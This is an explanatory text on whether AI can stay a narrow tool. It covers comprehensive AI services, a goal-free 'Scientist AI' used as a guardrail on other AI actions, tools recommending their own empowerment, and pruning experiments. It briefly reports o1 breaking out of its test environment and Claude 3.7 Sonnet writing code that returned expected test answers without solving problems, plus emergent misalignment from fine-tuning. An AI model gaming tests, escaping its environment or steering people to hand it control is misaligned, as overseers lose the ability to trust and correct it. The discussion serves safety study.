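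Whether a system is narrow is a separate question from whether people control it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes "tool AI" as an alternative to AI that can do everything people can, and its definition includes general-purpose models as long as people have guaranteed control over them. A general model that only answers questions could be a broad tool, while a program that sets prices by itself is a narrow agent. Two of the best-known proposals limit a system's task or goals but allow it to know a great deal.

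### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could get all the benefits of a very capable general AI without building a single agent with general abilities. Developers would instead build a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover any task people wanted done. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

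Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, returns another, and is then finished. It may need to know a lot about history, psychology and chemistry to translate well. But if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, any computing it spends on something else counts against it. Gathering resources or trying to stay switched on would make it a worse translator. Drexler concludes that strong optimisation for a bounded task restricts what a system does.

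Drexler also separates learning from competence. People learn as they work, but developers can train a system, freeze it, test it and release it as a fixed product. Improving AI then becomes a set of separate jobs, such as designing chips, developing training methods and testing prototypes, none of which requires a system that can do everything or rewrite itself.

He doesn't claim that this would make AI safe. He expects services to give bad actors more power and to make dangerous agents easier to build, and he accepts that people will want some systems that plan and act. He also says that more study is needed of the conditions that would prevent a set of services from behaving like an agent.

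The industry has since moved towards general models. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent systems in any field are now general ones, and that developers who want a specialist usually fine-tune a general model. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI* that when groups of AI agents divide up work today, their specialisation is often superficial, because the agents are the same general model with different instructions. A language model translating a letter fits Drexler's description of a bounded service, but only the user's request limits it to translation, and the next request can be for a completely different task.

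### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues would keep a system's knowledge broad and remove its goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data and weights each one. An inference machine uses the weighted theories to answer questions, and its answers are always probabilities.

A theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how briefly it can be stated. Suppose each extra bit of length halves the weight. If two theories fit the data equally well and take 10 and 12 bits to state, their weights are 80% and 20%. If the shorter theory gives an action a 1% chance of causing serious harm and the longer one gives it 50%, the system's estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. Ordinary training could produce a system that uses only the shorter theory and estimates 1%. One intended use of the system is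 as a guardrail, which checks another AI system's proposed actions and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would block this action if it used the averaged estimate, but not if it used the shorter theory alone.

Each question has a single correct probability given the theories and data, so the system should have no freedom to choose an answer because of its effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring its answers closer to the correct ones. Predictions can still influence events, as credit scores do, so the researchers suggest asking about an imagined world in which the system's answer changes nothing. In the earlier example where higher interest rates caused defaults, a lender could ask how many borrowers would default at the old rate. The correct answer is 10%, whatever rate the lender then charges.

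Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of today's leading models. Researchers have used the underlying methods only for theories about particular fields, which were short enough for a fairly small network to generate. A trained network would also only approximate the correct probabilities. A user could turn the system into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it for what someone with a certain goal would do next, then carries out the answer. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the system to screen questions and answers, but they say technical measures can't solve this problem without laws and international treaties. The design therefore offers more protection against goals that arise during training than against goals that somebody adds later.

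### Would buyers accept tools?

Holden Karnofsky proposed an early version of tool AI in 2011, with Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action scores highest. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action.

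In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern thinks people will end up preferring agents to tools, partly because waiting for a person is slow. Suppose a credit model scores an application in one second and a loan officer takes nine minutes to review it. Making the model instantaneous would shorten the process by only 0.2%, but removing the review would make it 541 times faster. Gwern also points out that people want results more than advice. For example, a driver wants directions in order to reach a destination.

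Human checks may also lose their value as systems improve. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs, and they originally chose most of the moves themselves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the human players. Lenders have already removed people from some decisions, as in the car-loan experiment.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data learns more efficiently. In the earlier example, a lender tested whether it was wrong to refuse taxi drivers by approving 500 of them, which would cost about 3,000 if their true risk was 25%. A system that followed the results as they arrived might stop after 100 loans if 25 had defaulted. It would have lost about 600 and could use the rest of the budget to test another group. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to just answer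 questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

The argument about intelligence is less relevant to danger than it seems. Gwern uses "actions" very broadly, to include a network concentrating on part of its input or a program choosing a learning rate. KataGo's search directs its own computation in this sense, but KataGo can only play Go. The best systems may need to make choices about data and computing without needing any power over the wider world. The economic argument is harder to answer, because a company that insists on human approval may lose business to one that doesn't.

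### Where the ability comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't insist that a person approve every decision. He disagrees with Gwern about whether tools and agents compete. Barak thinks they specialise, and that most of the intelligence comes from models trained to make predictions on fixed data, because it's hard to find a better way of turning computation into ability. For example, he estimates that 99.9% of the computation used to build GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, went into predicting text, and a light additional stage made it a useful chatbot.

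That figure no longer describes the leading models. According to Genewein and colleagues, later training stages, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computation as text prediction, or more. Barak's broader point may still hold, since these stages start with a model that has already learned a great deal from prediction. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to where dangerous behaviour comes from. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on only about 6,000 examples caused emergent misalignment. Similarly, a small addition to a very capable predictor might make it an agent.

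### Can a tool become an agent?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend that people turn it into an agent. Suppose someone asks a planning system for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the system itself, which may be more capable than anyone on their staff, so for many goals the best plan could be to put the system in charge. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could have the same effect by requiring people to consult the system constantly and follow its advice.

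One commenter on the post objected that a tool told to do a limited job and then stop would not turn itself into an agent that keeps going. The reply was that telling a system to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Another commenter suggested that the problem begins when a system can reason about changes to itself.

Armstrong's argument requires a planner that can represent itself as a resource, and a person who follows its advice. A credit model or a Go engine cannot express such a plan. But if a lender asked a general model how to reduce losses from late payments, the model might reasonably suggest letting software contact borrowers and agree new terms without waiting for staff. The model wouldn't need a hidden goal to suggest this, and the lender might agree because it was good advice.

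Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that developers can't make an AI system a docile tool just by wanting it to be one. They think training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, because longer and harder tasks require more initiative. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. They add that companies are deliberately building agents because customers and investors want them.

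Those examples come from general models that could act on a computer. Training for effectiveness hasn't had the same result in the narrow systems that researchers have studied, such as the Sokoban network, which learned to plan only within its puzzle. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger for long tasks in the real world, where a system that gives up at the first obstacle isn't much use. If they are right, developers have a reason to prefer short, bounded tasks.

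### Learning a narrow skill from broad data

Even if customers would accept narrow systems, developers might struggle to make them good enough. To study this, Michaud and colleagues trained small neural networks on a parity puzzle. The parity of a group of binary digits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise, so 1011 has parity 1 and 1001 has parity 0.

Each puzzle has four control digits followed by 64 task digits. Each control digit corresponds to a different set of four task digits, and the network has to discover which four. If only one control digit is on, the correct answer is the parity of its four task digits. If all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 corresponding task digits.

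The 16-digit problem is very hard to learn directly. When the digits are random, knowing 15 of them gives no information about the answer, because the last one can always change it. A network that has learned part of the rule therefore predicts no better than one that has learned none of it, so gradient descent has almost no signal to follow.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-digit problem alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of that problem and the four smaller ones, 27 learned it, typically within 200 million examples, only a fifth of which were of the 16-digit problem.

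The smaller problems probably helped because they are parts of the larger one. If the four groups have parities 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer for all 16 digits is the parity of 1011, which is 1. A network that has already learned the four parities only needs to combine them. Networks with two hidden layers, which can compute the four parities first and then combine them, learned much faster than networks with one.

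The researchers call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to be trained on large collections of text. Even the "broad" training covered only five closely related puzzles, so the network that learned them was still narrow. The result suggests that learning a skill can require training on its component skills, but that may take far less training than learning everything.

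How narrow a strong system can be probably depends on the field. Genewein and colleagues mention AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as examples of superhuman performance in a single domain. Programming may involve understanding what people write about almost any subject, which would help explain why the best programming systems are general.

### Removing skills from a general model

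Developers could also train a general model and then remove the skills they don't want. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or deleting parts of a network. They switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much the average loss on the desired skill changed. They then deleted the neurons that made the least difference and briefly trained the remaining network on that skill to recover lost performance.

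One experiment tested pruning on small networks that had learned two nine-digit parity problems, along with the smaller problems that make up each one. Pruning a network to keep its skill at one nine-digit problem often left some ability at the other that could be recovered. The two skills used some of the same neurons, and the amount of overlap varied between training runs.

The researchers had more success when they first continued training on the desired problem with an extra penalty for each neuron. The penalty is a small constant times the square root of the sum of the neuron's squared weights. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 times the constant to the loss. Shrinking a neuron's weights reduces this penalty at the same rate until they reach zero, so training tends to shut down entire neurons that the desired skill doesn't need. After this training, the researchers couldn't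 recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they pruned.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, to specialise in predicting Python code. Pruning it and then training it further took less data than training a small model from scratch or to imitate a larger one. However, after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. The model therefore didn't appear to have separate neurons for Python and for everything else.

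Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned language models could still do, which is the most important question for safety. A coding model that can still manipulate people is narrow only in how its owners use it. The researchers also leave open whether general models contain many separate skills that developers could copy into smaller systems, or rely on one general method of reasoning. If they rely on one general method, developers might find it hard to build an equally strong narrow system.

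### Narrow parts joined together

Narrow models can also behave unexpectedly when their outputs affect one another. Suppose a lender has a scoring model that estimates default risk, a pricing model that chooses the most profitable interest rate for each customer, and a marketing model that decides who gets a letter offering a loan. Some customers are settled and have offers from other banks, while others are financially stretched and have few alternatives. The table shows the lender's average profit per letter.

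| Interest on a repaid loan of 100 | Letter to a settled customer | Letter to a stretched customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 2.08 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 2.43 |

For example, 24% of stretched customers accept a loan at the highest rate, and 17.5% of those default. If a default costs the lender 60, each letter earns an average of 0.24 × (25 × 0.825 − 60 × 0.175), or 2.43.

The lender starts by charging everyone 10, so the marketing model sends letters to settled customers. Then the lender lets the pricing model set the rates, and it keeps settled customers at 10 and charges stretched ones 25. The marketing model's objective hasn't changed, but it now sends the letters to stretched customers because they have become more profitable. Their default rate rises from 10% to 17.5%. The scoring model learns the new default rate from the lender's records and predicts it accurately,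 and the lender keeps approving the loans because the interest more than covers the losses.

None of the three models has the objective of finding people with few alternatives and charging them more, but together they do this. The combined system also adapts to obstacles. If a new law limits interest to 20%, the pricing model lowers the rate to 20%, and the marketing model keeps writing to the same people because they are still the most profitable. This resembles the pursuit of a goal, although the system can only send letters, set rates and approve loans.

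Testing each model separately would not reveal the problem, since all three work as intended. The lender would have to test them together. It could then break the connection, for instance by having the marketing model rank customers by expected profit at a standard rate of 10.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that much larger combinations, such as fully automated companies, could become "group agents" with different motivations from their members. They think this could happen by design or emerge from a market of AI services like the one Drexler describes. This is speculation about future systems with at least human-level abilities. A more immediate concern is that a lender could put a language model in charge of its scoring, pricing and marketing models and let it run campaigns or change the models' objectives. The system as a whole would then no longer be narrow, even though each of the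 three models still was.

### Credit scoring in EU law

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk because of the harm their scores can do, not because the systems might develop unintended goals. A credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan or has access to housing and other essential services, and it can perpetuate discrimination. A model with no goals can cause these harms, so the Act requires measures such as risk management, good-quality data and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, and those for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, describes the amendment.
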